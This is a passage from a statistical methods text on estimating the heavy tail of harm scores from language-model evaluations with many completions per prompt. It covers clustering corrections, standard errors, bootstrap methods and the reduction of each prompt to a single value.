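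Scores can therefore be dependent without inflating the variance. In the completion-driven regime, D tends to 1 as the threshold rises. The earlier example of that regime has χ = 0.027 at the top 1% of scores. Substituting this value into the formula with r = 20 gives D = 1.5, but the true value is already almost exactly 1.

*The tail empirical process for some long memory sequences* (2010) proves a version of this result for volatility models that multiply a slowly changing factor by an independent heavy-tailed draw. Even when the factor has long memory, the Hill estimator's variance is still γ²/k in the limit.

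Bladt and colleagues also obtain a variance without extra terms for dependence, for a version of the estimator that gives weight only to observations made under similar conditions, such as similar market volatility. As they narrow the range of conditions, two neighbouring extremes rarely both fall within it, but the effective sample shrinks and the estimator converges more slowly. Narrowing the range doesn't help with repeated completions of one prompt, because they share that prompt and so fall within the range together.

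If χ̂ falls steadily as the threshold rises, the counts at one threshold probably overstate D.

### A check against autoregression

In a first-order autoregressive series, each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus a fresh shock:

X_t = φ · X_(t−1) + Z_t

Let φ lie between 0 and 1, and let the shocks be positive with a power-law tail. After a very large value, the following ones are close to φ, φ² and φ³ times its size. X_j therefore exceeds u only if X_0 exceeds u/φ^j, which has limiting probability χ_j = φ^(αj) given that X_0 exceeds u. Summing the series gives

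D = 1 + 2(φ^α + φ^(2α) + …) = (1 + φ^α) / (1 − φ^α)

This agrees with the factor that Drees reports for the Hill estimator applied to the absolute values of such a series.

We can also derive D from the cluster sizes. A cluster has more than n exceedances with probability φ^(nα), so its size N follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/(1 − φ^α), and E[N²]/E[N] = D.

With φ = 0.7 and α = 2, D is 1.49/0.51 = 2.9, and the standard error is 1.7 times the usual one. If α is 1 instead, D is 5.7. A heavier tail produces longer clusters because a shock far above the threshold takes more steps to decay below it. Analysts can avoid the inflation by applying the estimator to the residuals of a fitted model, but the estimate then depends on that model being right.

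### Prompts and the survey design effect

With repeated sampling, D needs no sum over lags. The mean size of the cluster around a randomly chosen exceedance is simply

D = 1 + (r − 1)χ

D is 1 if χ = 0 and r if a prompt's completions always exceed u together.

Survey statisticians use a formula of the same form. If interviewers question r people in each sampled household, the variance of the average answer is 1 + (r − 1)ρ times what it would be if the answers were independent, where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same household. Leslie Kish called this ratio the design effect. The formula for the tail index has χ in place of ρ.

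In the tail formula, r is still the total number of completions per prompt, not the average number of exceedances. In the running example, r = 20 and contributing prompts average 2.75 exceedances each. Using 2.75 for r would give D = 1.4, but the true value is 5.75.

If the number of completions r_i varies across prompts but is unrelated to how risky they are, Σr_i²/Σr_i replaces r. For example, if half the prompts have 10 completions and half have 30, the formula uses 25 rather than the average of 20, because three quarters of the exceedances come from the prompts with 30.

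Nested groups add another term. With a paraphrases per template and r completions per paraphrase,

D = 1 + (r − 1)χ + r(a − 1)χ_across

where χ_across is the conditional exceedance probability for completions of different paraphrases of one template. In the earlier benchmark, three templates each supplied 40 exceedances, five from each of eight paraphrases. An exceedance there has four others from its own paraphrase and 35 from related ones, so these counts give D = 40. An analyst who grouped by paraphrase would get D = 5 and a standard error almost three times too small.

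### Why the mean cluster size is not enough

A common shortcut divides k by the mean cluster size, 1/θ, to get the number of contributing prompts, and treats that number as the effective sample size. For the pooled estimator this gives too small an error, because D is at least 1/θ:

D = E[N²]/E[N] ≥ E[N] = 1/θ

The inequality holds because the variance of N, E[N²] − (E[N])², can't be negative. It also follows from Buriticá and Wintenberger's result that the limiting variance of the usual blocks estimator of θ, scaled by k, is θ²D − θ, which is non-negative only if D ≥ 1/θ.

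The shortcut gives every contributing prompt equal weight. But in the pooled estimator, a prompt with ten exceedances has ten times the weight of a prompt with one, so when clusters are uneven, the estimate varies more than it would with the same number of equally weighted prompts. The shortcut gives the right variance for a different estimator that uses only one value from each prompt.

D equals 1/θ only when all clusters have the same size. For this to hold at every high threshold, the exceedances in a cluster must be practically equal, so that they cross each threshold together. The moving maximum with θ = 1/3 meets this requirement because each large draw appears three times. It has χ_1 = 2/3 and χ_2 = 1/3, so D = 1 + 4/3 + 2/3 = 3. Repeated sampling at temperature zero also meets it, because all r completions of a prompt are identical, and both D and 1/θ equal r. At higher temperatures,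 scores vary within a prompt and D is normally larger than 1/θ.

The mean cluster size can be far smaller than D. In evaluation C, one prompt supplied 100 exceedances and 100 others supplied one each. If those clusters are typical of the population, the mean cluster size is 1.98, but D is (100² + 100)/200 = 50.5. Using the mean in place of D would then give about a fifth of the true standard error.

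In the running example the shortcut gets worse as r grows:

| Completions per prompt, r | D | Mean cluster size, 1/θ | Standard error from 1/θ as a share of the true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.14 | 96% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 87% |
| 20 | 5.75 | 2.75 | 69% |
| 100 | 25.75 | 7.01 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 250.75 | 34.7 | 37% |

The choice hardly matters at two completions per prompt, but at 1,000 the shortcut gives just over a third of the true error. D grows in proportion to r, while the mean cluster size grows more slowly because extra completions also add prompts with only one or two exceedances.

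### The standard error in the running example

Take 1,000 prompts with 20 completions each and use the top 1% of scores, so k = 200. With γ = 0.5 and χ = 0.25:

| Assumption | Variance factor | Effective number of exceedances | Standard error of γ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores | 1 | 200 | 0.035 |
| Correction by mean cluster size | 2.75 | 73 | 0.059 |
| Correct variance | 5.75 | 35 | 0.085 |

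The 200 exceedances come from about 73 prompts but are equivalent to only 35 independent exceedances. This effective number, k/D, cannot exceed the number of contributing prompts, because D is at least 1/θ.

The larger error matters most for extrapolation. An estimate of 0.50 has an approximate 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.67, compared with 0.43 to 0.57 under the usual formula, which assumes independence. If 1% of scores exceed u, the predicted number above 10u is 10 to 315 per million, compared with 47 to 176 under the usual formula.

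The tail exponent α = 1/γ has the same relative standard error, √(D/k), which is 17% in this example. These figures use the true values of γ and χ, which an analyst would have to estimate.

### Where the theory stops

The limit theorems apply only if the effective number k/D grows. A large k isn't enough if most of the exceedances come from a few prompts.

Resnick and Stărică's consistency theorem has a condition of this kind. It requires the expected number of other exceedances among the k observations following a typical exceedance to become negligible compared with k. For prompts, this means (r − 1)χ must be small compared with k. Evaluation B fails this condition because each of its 200 exceedances has 49 others from the same prompt, so k/D is only 4. Putting D = 50 into the formula gives a standard error of 0.25, but the normal approximation has little support with four contributing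 prompts.

More completions per prompt can't fix this. As r grows with the m prompts and the threshold fixed, k and D increase at almost the same rate, and k/D approaches mq/χ. In the running example, with 1,000 prompts and the top 1% of scores, k/D rises from 35 at r = 20 toward a limit of 40. With 200 prompts, the limit is 8.

The estimate still converges as r increases, but to a value specific to those prompts. For a typical fixed set of 200 prompts from the running example, it converges to about 0.42 using the top 1% of scores, 0.30 using the top 0.1%, and 0.15 using the top 14 in a million. The population value is 0.5.

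Treating the completions as independent would give each of these values a tiny standard error. At the top 1%, the corrected formula gives a standard error of 0.18. At the top 0.1%, k/D is at most 0.8, which is less than one independent exceedance, so no standard error is meaningful.

In the completion-driven regime, a few prompts can be enough, because each has the same γ as the population. With many completions per prompt, an analyst can check for this regime by estimating the tail of each contributing prompt separately. If the individual estimates agree with the pooled one and stay level as the threshold rises, the sampled prompts probably share a tail index. If the individual estimates keep falling while the pooled estimate from a larger set of prompts does not, the heavy tail comes from differences between prompts, and only more prompts will make the estimate more precise.

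## Compute a standard error and a confidence interval

The variance of the Hill estimator is γ²D/k, and an analyst has to estimate both γ and D from one evaluation. If every score is stored with its prompt, there are four practical ways to do this, all starting from the same table. For each prompt i with at least one exceedance, the analyst records the number of exceedances, N_i, and the sum of their log ratios, L_i. The N_i add up to k and the L_i add up to kγ̂. If the prompts come from templates that the evaluators sampled at random, each row should represent a template instead of a prompt.

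### Four standard errors for labeled prompts

The plug-in method estimates D from the counts alone:

D̂ = ΣN_i² / k  and  SE = γ̂ · √(D̂/k)

This D̂ equals 1 + (r − 1)χ̂. It includes exceedances that share a prompt by chance. With r = 100 and the top 1% of scores, independent scores would give a D̂ of about 2, although the true D is 1. Subtracting k/m, the average number of exceedances per prompt, removes this excess, but makes little difference when k/m is small. A larger problem is that D̂ is too large if χ decreases at score levels above the threshold.

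The cluster-robust method also uses the sizes of the exceedances. For each prompt, compute

R_i = L_i − N_i · γ̂

which is the sum of log(X/u) − γ̂ over that prompt's exceedances. Then

SE = √(ΣR_i²) / k

The error in γ̂ is approximately a sum of independent contributions, one per prompt, and R_i/k estimates the contribution of prompt i. The formula is the sample version of Buriticá and Wintenberger's per-cluster expression for the limiting variance, and it requires no assumption about χ. If a prompt affects how often its completions exceed u but not by how much, the deviations within the prompt tend to cancel, so R_i stays small. For a weighted Hill estimate, the analyst multiplies each deviation by its weight before adding, and divides by the sum of the weights instead of k.

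A bootstrap repeats the whole calculation on resampled prompts:

1. Draw m prompts at random, with replacement, from all m prompts, including those without exceedances.
2. Pool all the scores of the drawn prompts, counting a prompt twice if it came up twice.
3. Find the new threshold, which is the value ranked k + 1, and compute the Hill estimate from the k values above it.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the estimates is the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles give a 95% interval.

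Resampling single completions instead of whole prompts would break up the clusters and give roughly γ̂/√k, the error for independent scores. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for mean scores unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated, and here both are. The bootstrap can also produce an interval for any quantity the decision depends on, such as the predicted rate of scores above some fixed level, and that interval will include the uncertainty in the threshold.

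The fourth method leaves out one prompt at a time. With the threshold fixed, the estimate without prompt i is

γ̂(−i) = (kγ̂ − L_i) / (k − N_i)

and the standard error is the square root of Σ(γ̂(−i) − γ̂)². Prompts without exceedances add nothing to the sum. The textbook version, called the jackknife, measures deviations from the average of the γ̂(−i) and multiplies the sum by (m − 1)/m, but with hundreds of prompts this makes little difference. The individual γ̂(−i) are worth as much as the standard error, because they show which prompts the estimate depends on.

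The last three methods are closely related. The deviation γ̂(−i) − γ̂ equals −R_i/(k − N_i), so leaving out prompts gives the cluster-robust formula with a smaller divisor for prompts with many exceedances. The variance of the bootstrap estimates is, to a first approximation, the cluster-robust variance, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

### Twelve exceedances from five prompts

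Suppose an evaluation with a few hundred prompts has twelve exceedances, all from five prompts. Prompt A has log ratios of 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Prompt B has 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and prompts C, D and E have 0.1 each. The twelve values add up to 6.0, so γ̂ = 6.0/12 = 0.5.

| Prompt | N_i | L_i | R_i | R_i² | Estimate without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
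| B | 3 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| C, D and E, each | 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Under independence, the standard error is 0.5/√12 = 0.144.

For the plug-in method, the squared counts add up to 36 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 48, so D̂ is 48/12 = 4 and the standard error is 0.5 · √(4/12) = 0.289.

For the cluster-robust method, the R_i² add up to 2.25 + 0.09 + 3 · 0.16 = 2.82. The standard error is √2.82/12 = 0.140.

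Leaving out one prompt at a time gives deviations of −0.25, 0.033, 0.036, 0.036 and 0.036. The square root of the sum of their squares is 0.260.

The example lists no scores below the threshold, so we can't run a full bootstrap, but we can roughly describe the result with u held fixed. A resample leaves out prompt A about 37% of the time, includes it once about 37% of the time, and includes it twice about 18% of the time. If the other four prompts each appear once, the estimates are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.58 respectively. The bootstrap distribution therefore has separate clumps, which depend on how often A appears, and is far from normal. About one resample in 150 would contain none of the five prompts and give no estimate, which is one reason to recompute the threshold for each resample.

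### Why the cluster-robust error fails with few prompts

The cluster-robust standard error of 0.140 is slightly smaller than the standard error that assumes independent scores. One prompt supplies half of the exceedances, and removing it halves the estimate, but an analyst who calculated only these two standard errors would conclude that clustering made no difference.

The method measures each prompt's deviation from γ̂, but a prompt with many exceedances pulls γ̂ towards itself. Prompt A's log ratios average 0.75 and the others average 0.25. Since A supplies half of the data, γ̂ lies halfway between them, and A appears to deviate by only 0.25 although it differs from the other prompts by 0.50. If all the exceedances came from a single prompt, its R_i and the standard error would both be zero, however uncertain the estimate was.

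We can calculate the size of this bias in a simple case. Suppose the log ratios within a prompt are all equal, and that each prompt's value is an independent exponential draw with mean γ. For given counts, the true variance of γ̂ is then γ²ΣN_i²/k². The cluster-robust variance averages

(γ²/k²) · ΣN_i² · [1 − 2N_i/k + ΣN_j²/k²]

where the bracket allows for the prompt's pull on γ̂. For c prompts with equal counts, this is 1 − 1/c of the true variance, or 80% when c = 5. Uneven counts make it much worse. The table gives the average estimated variance as a share of the true one, for the five prompts above and for a case with 40 prompts and 200 exceedances that the next part describes.

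| Method | Five prompts | Forty prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 133% | 112% |
| Cluster-robust | 48% | 64% |
| Leaving out one prompt | 136% | 109% |

In this case, the plug-in and leave-one-out methods overestimate the standard error on average, but with five prompts any single estimate can be far from its average. None of the three standard errors in the worked example is very reliable. The most sensible choice is 0.289, because it is the largest and doesn't depend on how the five prompts happened to turn out. It does assume that χ is stable, which five prompts can't test.

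When many prompts contribute exceedances and none dominates, the cluster-robust method becomes preferable because its bias is small and it remains valid when χ falls above the threshold. Suppose 100 prompts have two exceedances each and γ̂ = 0.5. The plug-in method gives D̂ = 2 and a standard error of 0.050. If the cluster-robust standard error is close to 0.035, two exceedances from the same prompt are probably no more alike in size than two from different prompts, and the smaller error is the better estimate.

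### Forty prompts that are worth eight exceedances

A more realistic evaluation might have k = 200 exceedances from 40 prompts. One prompt gives 60, three give 20 each, eight give 3 each and 28 give 2 each. The sum of the squared counts is

3,600 + 1,200 + 72 + 112 = 4,984

so D̂ = 4,984/200 = 24.9, and the effective number of exceedances is 200/24.9, or about 8. With γ̂ = 0.5 the standard error is 0.18, five times the 0.035 that the formula for independent scores gives.

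D̂ depends almost entirely on four of the 40 contributing prompts. These four account for 96% of the sum of squared counts, and the largest alone accounts for 72%. The other 36 prompts together supply 80 exceedances.

The usual normal interval, γ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.15 to 0.85. There are several reasons not to trust it.

The central limit theorem requires many contributions, none of which dominates. Even eight equal and independent exceedances would be too few. The average of eight exponential log ratios has a gamma distribution, so a nominal 95% normal interval would contain the true γ only 89% of the time. Nearly all the misses would be intervals that lie too low and understate how heavy the tail is. With 35 independent exceedances, the effective number in the running example, coverage would be about 94%.

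The counts here are also very unequal. If log ratios within a prompt move together, as in the simple case above, the skewness of γ̂ is 1.4, compared with 0.7 for eight equal contributions. The true coverage is therefore probably below 89%.

D̂ is also unstable. If prompts like the largest one appear on average once per evaluation, 37% of evaluations would contain none. Without its largest prompt, this evaluation would have 140 exceedances above the same threshold, a D̂ of 9.9 and an effective number of 14. At γ̂ = 0.5 the standard error would be 0.13, so missing an important kind of prompt would make the evaluation look more precise.

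An interval on the logarithmic scale is better:

γ̂ · exp(±1.96 · √(D̂/k))

For this evaluation, the interval runs from 0.25 to 1.00. It can't include negative values, and taking reciprocals gives the matching interval for α, from 1 to 4. With eight equal and independent exceedances and a known D, it would contain the true γ about 94% of the time. That advantage shrinks when the counts are uneven and D is replaced by the estimate D̂, so 0.25 to 1.00 is best treated as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

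The range is too wide for most extrapolation. If 1% of scores exceed u, the predicted number of scores above 10u is between 1 and 1,000 per million.

In a case like this, the analyst should publish:

- the estimate, with k, r, m and the population of prompts it refers to
- the sorted list of exceedance counts per prompt, or at least the number of contributing prompts and the share of the largest
- D̂ and the effective number of exceedances
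- the estimates without each of the largest prompts
- the logarithmic interval, if any, with a warning that a few prompts determine it.

The estimates without the largest prompts will often be the most useful ones to report. Removing prompt i changes the estimate by N_i/(k − N_i) times the difference between γ̂ and that prompt's average log ratio. For the prompt with 60 exceedances, the multiplier is 0.43. If its log ratios average 0.7, removing it lowers the estimate to 0.41 and the predicted rate above 10u from 100 per million to about 38. If they average 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.59 and the predicted rate to nearly 200 per million. Readers can then look at the prompt and judge whether it belongs in the population, which they can't determine from a standard error.

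The analyst shouldn't delete the prompt to get a narrower interval. If the prompt is a legitimate draw from the population, the pooled tail includes prompts like it. Keeping only the highest score from each prompt would limit this prompt's weight, but the analyst would then be estimating the tail of per-prompt maxima instead of the pooled tail.

### Kernel and block methods for ordered data

When scores carry no prompt labels, the analyst has to rely on the order of the rows.

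Jonathan Hill proposed a kernel estimator of the variance for this situation. Let W_t be log(X_t/u) − γ̂ if the score at position t exceeds u, and zero otherwise. The estimated variance of γ̂ is

(1/k²) · Σ_s Σ_t w((s − t)/b) · W_s · W_t

The kernel w gives a weight of 1 to each exceedance paired with itself and smaller weights to pairs further apart. The bandwidth b sets how quickly the weights fall. A common choice is the Bartlett kernel, with weight 1 − |s − t|/b up to a distance of b and zero beyond. Setting the weight to 1 for two scores from the same prompt and 0 for all other pairs gives the cluster-robust formula.

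For independent data, the W_t defined above give the correct variance, γ²/k. Setting the log ratio to zero for rows below u and then centering every row by subtracting the overall average, kγ̂/n, would instead give 2γ²/k.

Hill proved that the kernel estimator converges to the right value under the same restrictions on the extremes as his normality theorem, so the analyst doesn't need a model of the series. With the Bartlett kernel and several other standard ones, the estimated variance can't be negative. The proof requires k to grow faster than √n, which excludes distributions that approach a power law extremely slowly, and the bandwidth b must not grow faster than k/√n. These conditions apply as n grows without limit, so they are little help in choosing b for a given log. With n = 20,000 and k = 200, k/√n is only 1.4.

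For the moving maximum, D is 3. At high thresholds and with unlimited data, the Bartlett kernel would give 1.67 with a bandwidth of b = 2, 2.73 with b = 10 and 2.97 with b = 100. A bandwidth that is too short leaves out real covariance, while one that is too long adds noise from unrelated pairs. It is sensible to calculate the standard error for several bandwidths and look for a range where it stops rising.

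A block bootstrap keeps neighbouring rows together. The analyst cuts the log into consecutive blocks, draws blocks with replacement, and divides the sum of their log ratios by their number of exceedances. In *Limit theorems for empirical processes of cluster functionals* (2009), Drees and Rootzén sketch a proof that this works for the Hill estimator in large samples, with a fixed threshold and limits on how large the block totals can be. Their result covers the spread of γ̂ around the average log ratio above u. That average differs from γ if the tail isn't yet a power law at u, so the interval doesn't account for bias from a threshold that is too low. Drees and Rootzén hope that the bootstrap does better in small samples than a normal interval with an estimated variance, but they don't prove it.

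A multiplier bootstrap keeps every block and gives it a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1. For the Hill estimator, each repetition divides the weighted sum of log ratios by the weighted number of exceedances. Drees (2015) proved in *Bootstrapping Empirical Processes of Cluster Functionals with Application to Extremograms* that such weights reproduce the right limiting distribution for a broad class of cluster statistics, under nearly the same conditions as the original limit theorems. The blocks can also be labeled prompts. If the weights are always positive, such as exponential draws with mean 1, every repetition includes prompt A, although A still dominates the result.

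Drees tested intervals from the multiplier bootstrap in simulations, but for a different statistic, the probability that a score exceeds u given that the score h steps earlier did. He simulated 10,000 series of 2,000 values from each of three models and aimed for 95% coverage. In the main model, a standard one for financial volatility, coverage was reasonably close to 95% when he used the top 5% of values and blocks of 100, but much too low at higher thresholds. Blocks of 20 usually did worse than blocks of 100, and two versions of an older block bootstrap did worse than the multiplier method throughout.

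The main cause was a lack of data. The top 1% of 2,000 values is only 20, and in many series no two of them were h steps apart. In those series, the estimate and every bootstrap repetition were zero, so the interval had no width. The Hill estimator never fails in quite this way, but its cluster-robust error is similarly zero when only one prompt contributes. In both cases, resampling can't produce variation that the sample doesn't contain.

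His remedy was to estimate the spread at a lower threshold, where there are more exceedances, and scale it up. To go from the top 5% to the top 1%, he multiplied the bootstrap errors by √5. Coverage came much closer to 95%, and the intervals for the top 1% were slightly too wide. An analyst could do the same with the Hill estimator by computing the standard error at k = 1,000 and multiplying it by √5 to use at k = 200. This assumes that γ and D are the same at both thresholds. If clustering weakens as the threshold rises, the scaled error will be too large. We can't tell from Drees's coverage figures how well this scaling, or any of the block methods, would work for γ̂.

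### Corrections for mean scores

Evaluators who report clustered standard errors usually do so for average scores, following Miller. His formula has the same form as the cluster-robust one. It sums the deviations from the overall mean within each group of related questions, squares each sum, adds the squares and divides by n². For the Hill estimator, the log ratios replace the scores, γ̂ replaces the mean and k replaces n.

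The size of the correction doesn't carry over, though. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in ten languages, from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, a factor of 1.9. That factor depends on how similar all the scores within a group are, while D depends only on the extremes.

The two can even go in opposite directions. The table compares the variance factors for two score models from earlier sections, both with 20 completions per prompt. It uses the mean of the log scores so that the variance of the mean is finite.

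| | Factor for the mean log score | D for the Hill estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Running example, prompt-driven | 3.5 | 5.75 |
| Completion-driven example | 10.5 | about 1 |

In the running example, the prompt explains only 13% of the variance of the log scores, because the exponential draws vary widely at the low end. The correction for the mean is therefore small, even though the extremes come from few prompts. In the completion-driven example, the prompt explains half of the variance, but the most extreme scores come from exceptional draws. Applying the correction for the mean there would make the standard error of γ̂ more than three times too large.

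The comparison isn't possible for the raw scores, because Miller's method relies on a central limit theorem that requires finite variance, and a power-law tail with γ of 0.5 or more has infinite variance. The log ratios used by the Hill estimator don't have this problem, since their variance is γ².

Miller's advice to average repeated answers within each question first also fails for tail estimation. In the example with five prompts, the prompts' average log ratios are 0.75, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.29 rather than the Hill estimate of 0.5, because averaging first gives a prompt with one exceedance as much weight as a prompt with six. Averaging the raw scores before choosing a threshold would estimate the tail of the prompt means, not the tail of the individual scores.

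His method for comparing two models does have a useful counterpart. If models 1 and 2 answer the same prompts, the standard error of the difference between their tail indices is the square root of

Σ(R_i1/k_1 − R_i2/k_2)²

where the sum runs over all prompts with an exceedance for either model. A bootstrap can do the same by drawing one set of prompts and recalculating both estimates from it. The interval for the difference will be narrower than one from separate errors if the same prompts produce unusually large exceedances for both models. With few contributing prompts, the formula has the same bias as before.

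Later work has extended Miller's approach to more models and more sources of error. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* fits one regression to any number of models. Its standard error matches Miller's clustered error when all pairs of questions within a group are equally correlated, so a difference between the two suggests that the correlations are unequal. In simulations with 250 groups, clustering raised the standard error by average factors of 1.4 to 2.1. The regression can fail when clustering is weak. In a first attempt on such data, it estimated the variance between groups as exactly zero, which would have led an analyst to report no clustering.

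Comparisons among many models need a stricter test. In the same work, which compared six models on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairwise differences were significant at the usual 5% level, but only three remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The same caution applies to ranking models by γ̂.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) adds variation from the judge model, prompt wording and temperature to the standard error. In his applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. In the safety data, the choice among three judges accounted for 44% of the variance of the mean score, and disagreements between judges about particular items for another 17%. More items don't reduce the variance from the choice of judge,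 so the coverage of the usual interval gets worse as the evaluation grows. Messing also describes NIST AI 800-3, a report from the US standards agency that separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of questions. Similarly, a fixed list of prompts has a different tail from the population it came from.

All of this work concerns means, but the point about judges also applies to tails. A judge that multiplies every score by a constant leaves γ̂ unchanged. But if one judge's scores equal another's raised to the power 1.2, the first gives a tail index 1.2 times as large, such as 0.60 instead of 0.50, even though both judges rank all completions identically. None of the four procedures can detect this difference, because the same judge scored every prompt and leaving out or resampling prompts doesn't change the judge. The analyst would have to score the completions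 with a second judge and report both estimates.

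## Reduce each prompt to one value

An analyst can avoid the clustering correction by replacing each prompt's r scores with a single number. Because the prompts are independent, the m numbers are too, and the usual standard error γ/√k applies. The number can be the prompt's highest score, one score chosen at random, an estimated prompt effect or an elicitation probability. Some of these choices change the tail being estimated, and others discard most of the data.

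### Keep the highest score

Let M be the highest of a prompt's r scores. The definition of θ_r gives

P(M > x) = r · θ_r(x) · P(X > x)

Since θ_r(x) lies between 1/r and 1, the factor r · θ_r(x) lies between 1 and r. For a fixed r, a factor bounded this way can't change the exponent of a power law, so M has the same tail index γ as the pooled scores.

Suppose the analyst keeps the threshold u from the pooled analysis. The k exceedances come from θk prompts, so θk maxima lie above u. The Hill estimator based on these maxima has variance γ²/(θk), compared with γ²D/k for the pooled estimator. Because D is at least 1/θ, the variance from the maxima is no larger than the pooled variance. In the running example, with 1,000 prompts and 20 completions each, the 200 exceedances reduce to 73 maxima, and the standard error falls from 0.085 to 0.059. If 1% of scores exceed u, the predicted number above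 10u is 25 to 237 per million, compared with 10 to 315 for the pooled estimator.

Discarding 127 of 200 exceedances improves the estimate because every contributing prompt then has the same weight, however many exceedances it has. The gain is therefore largest when the counts are uneven. The standard error falls from 0.18 to 0.08 in the earlier evaluation with 200 exceedances from 40 prompts, but stays at 0.25 in evaluation B, where four prompts have 50 exceedances each.

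All of these figures describe the limit at high thresholds, but taking maxima can introduce a large bias at the thresholds an analyst can use in practice.

### Why maxima can overestimate the tail

Keeping only each prompt's largest exceedance raises the average log ratio. Giving every prompt equal weight usually lowers it, because prompts with many exceedances tend to have the largest ones. The two effects cancel if θ_r is constant above u, as it nearly is in the running example. If θ_r rises with the threshold, the maxima have a heavier tail than the pooled scores over that range, and the estimate is too high.

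This bias can be large. In the population that has the same harm labels as the running example and exceedance sizes that don't depend on the prompt, the largest of j independent log ratios has mean γ · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j). Averaged over the cluster sizes for r = 20, this mean is 1.52γ, so the maxima give an estimate of about 0.76 when the true γ is 0.5. The pooled estimator has no bias here, and its standard error is only 0.035 because D is 1.

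Using only each prompt's maximum can bias the estimate even when scores are independent. Suppose all scores are independent draws from an exact power law with γ = 0.5, and the threshold is at the top 1%. Some prompts will have two or more exceedances by chance, and keeping only the largest raises the estimate to 0.52 with r = 20 and to 0.63 with r = 100. The bias disappears as the threshold rises, but few maxima may then remain above it.

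A simple check is to compute both estimates at the same threshold, since they should roughly agree if the clustering is stable above u. In the population with the same harm labels, they would be 0.50 and 0.76, and with 1,000 prompts that gap is more than three standard errors. Resampling whole prompts and recomputing both estimates gives an interval for the difference. If the maxima give a clearly higher value, the analyst should use the pooled estimate with the cluster-robust error.

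Keeping one value per cluster is common with time series, where it's called declustering. Drees considers it most suitable when the clusters are short, easy to separate and physically meaningful. His example is a study by de Haan and de Ronde of sea conditions near the Dutch coast, recorded every three hours, which kept the highest value of each variable from each storm. He advises against declustering when clusters are large, because it wastes information, or when the analyst must decide subjectively where one cluster ends. Fawcett and Walshaw simulated clustered environmental extremes and found bias in estimates from cluster maxima. They recommended keeping all exceedances and correcting the standard error.

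Prompt labels remove the subjective choices about where each cluster ends. The clusters can still be long, though, and with hundreds of completions per prompt the bias could be considerable.

### Return from maxima to single completions

To get the probability that a single completion scores above x, the analyst divides the probability that a prompt's highest score exceeds x by r · θ_r(x). In the running example, a prompt's highest score exceeds 100 with probability 1,450 in a million. Dividing by 20 and by θ = 0.36 gives the correct rate for one completion, 200 in a million, whereas dividing by 20 alone gives 73 in a million.

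Maxima alone can't supply that factor. Drees describes the equivalent result for time series, which Leadbetter proved in 1983. If the maximum of many independent values has limiting distribution G, the maximum of a dependent series whose values have the same individual distribution has limiting distribution G^θ. For a power-law tail, raising G to the power θ leaves γ unchanged and multiplies the scale by θ^γ. With θ = 0.36 and γ = 0.5, that multiplier is 0.6, so the dependent series' maxima have the same limiting distribution as the maxima of independent values that are all 40% smaller.

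In practice, the analyst can take γ from the maxima and the starting rate k/n from all the completions:

P(X > x) ≈ (k/n) · (x/u)^(−1/γ̂)

This is the same as dividing by r · θ̂(u), so it assumes that θ is the same at x as at u. If θ rises from 0.36 at u to 1 at x, the formula overstates the rate at x by a factor of 2.75, even with the correct γ for the maxima over that range.

### Keep one completion at random

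Choosing one of each prompt's r completions at random gives m independent draws from the pooled distribution. The target is then the pooled tail, the usual standard error is valid, and there is no bias from selecting large values. The analyst doesn't need θ, χ or D.

Reducing each prompt to one value leaves only about k/r exceedances, so the variance is γ²r/k. This is never smaller than the pooled estimator's γ²D/k, because D can't exceed r. The table compares the methods for 1,000 prompts with 20 completions each, using the top 1% of the pooled scores.

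| Scores used | Expected number above u | Standard error, running example | Average estimate, running example | Average estimate, same harm labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All completions | 200 | 0.085 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prompt maxima | 73 | 0.059 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| One random completion | 10 | 0.158 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The loss is limited when completions of the same prompt resemble each other. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the survey design effect to repeated attempts at one problem. If any two attempts have correlation ρ, then any number of attempts is worth at most 1/ρ independent ones for estimating an average success rate. With ρ = 0.1, even a thousand attempts are worth fewer than ten independent ones. In the running example, where χ = 0.25 replaces ρ, the 20 completions of a prompt are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and unlimited completions would be worth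 four.

One completion per prompt is enough when the evaluation has many prompts or when completions of the same prompt are almost identical. With 30,000 prompts, as in Zhou's toxicity study, the top 1% contains 300 scores, and the estimate of γ for a power-law tail would have a relative standard error of about 6%. With 1,000 prompts, the top 1% contains only ten scores, and the relative standard error is 32%.

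To recover the lost precision, an analyst could repeat the random choice many times and average the estimates. If each selection contains enough exceedances, the average is close to the pooled estimate and has nearly the same variance. The spread of the estimates across selections isn't a valid standard error, because every selection uses the same prompts.

The choice of completion must also be random. If evaluators stop sampling a prompt as soon as it produces a harmful answer, the last completion will be an extreme one, and using it would make the estimated tail too heavy.

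### Fit a model and use its residuals

The analyst can also model the dependence, subtract the predicted part, and apply the Hill estimator to the residuals. For an autoregressive series, X_t = φ · X_(t−1) + Z_t, the residuals are X_t − φ̂ · X_(t−1), where φ̂ is the estimate of φ. They approximate the independent shocks Z_t, which have the same γ as the series. The estimator's variance is then γ²/k instead of γ²D/k.

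Resnick and Stărică concluded that using residuals is more efficient. Drees notes that this comparison holds in general only if both estimators use the same k. The best k depends on how quickly a tail settles into a power law, and the tail of the shocks may settle faster or slower than that of the series. If it settles more slowly, the residual method can be less accurate even when the model is correct.

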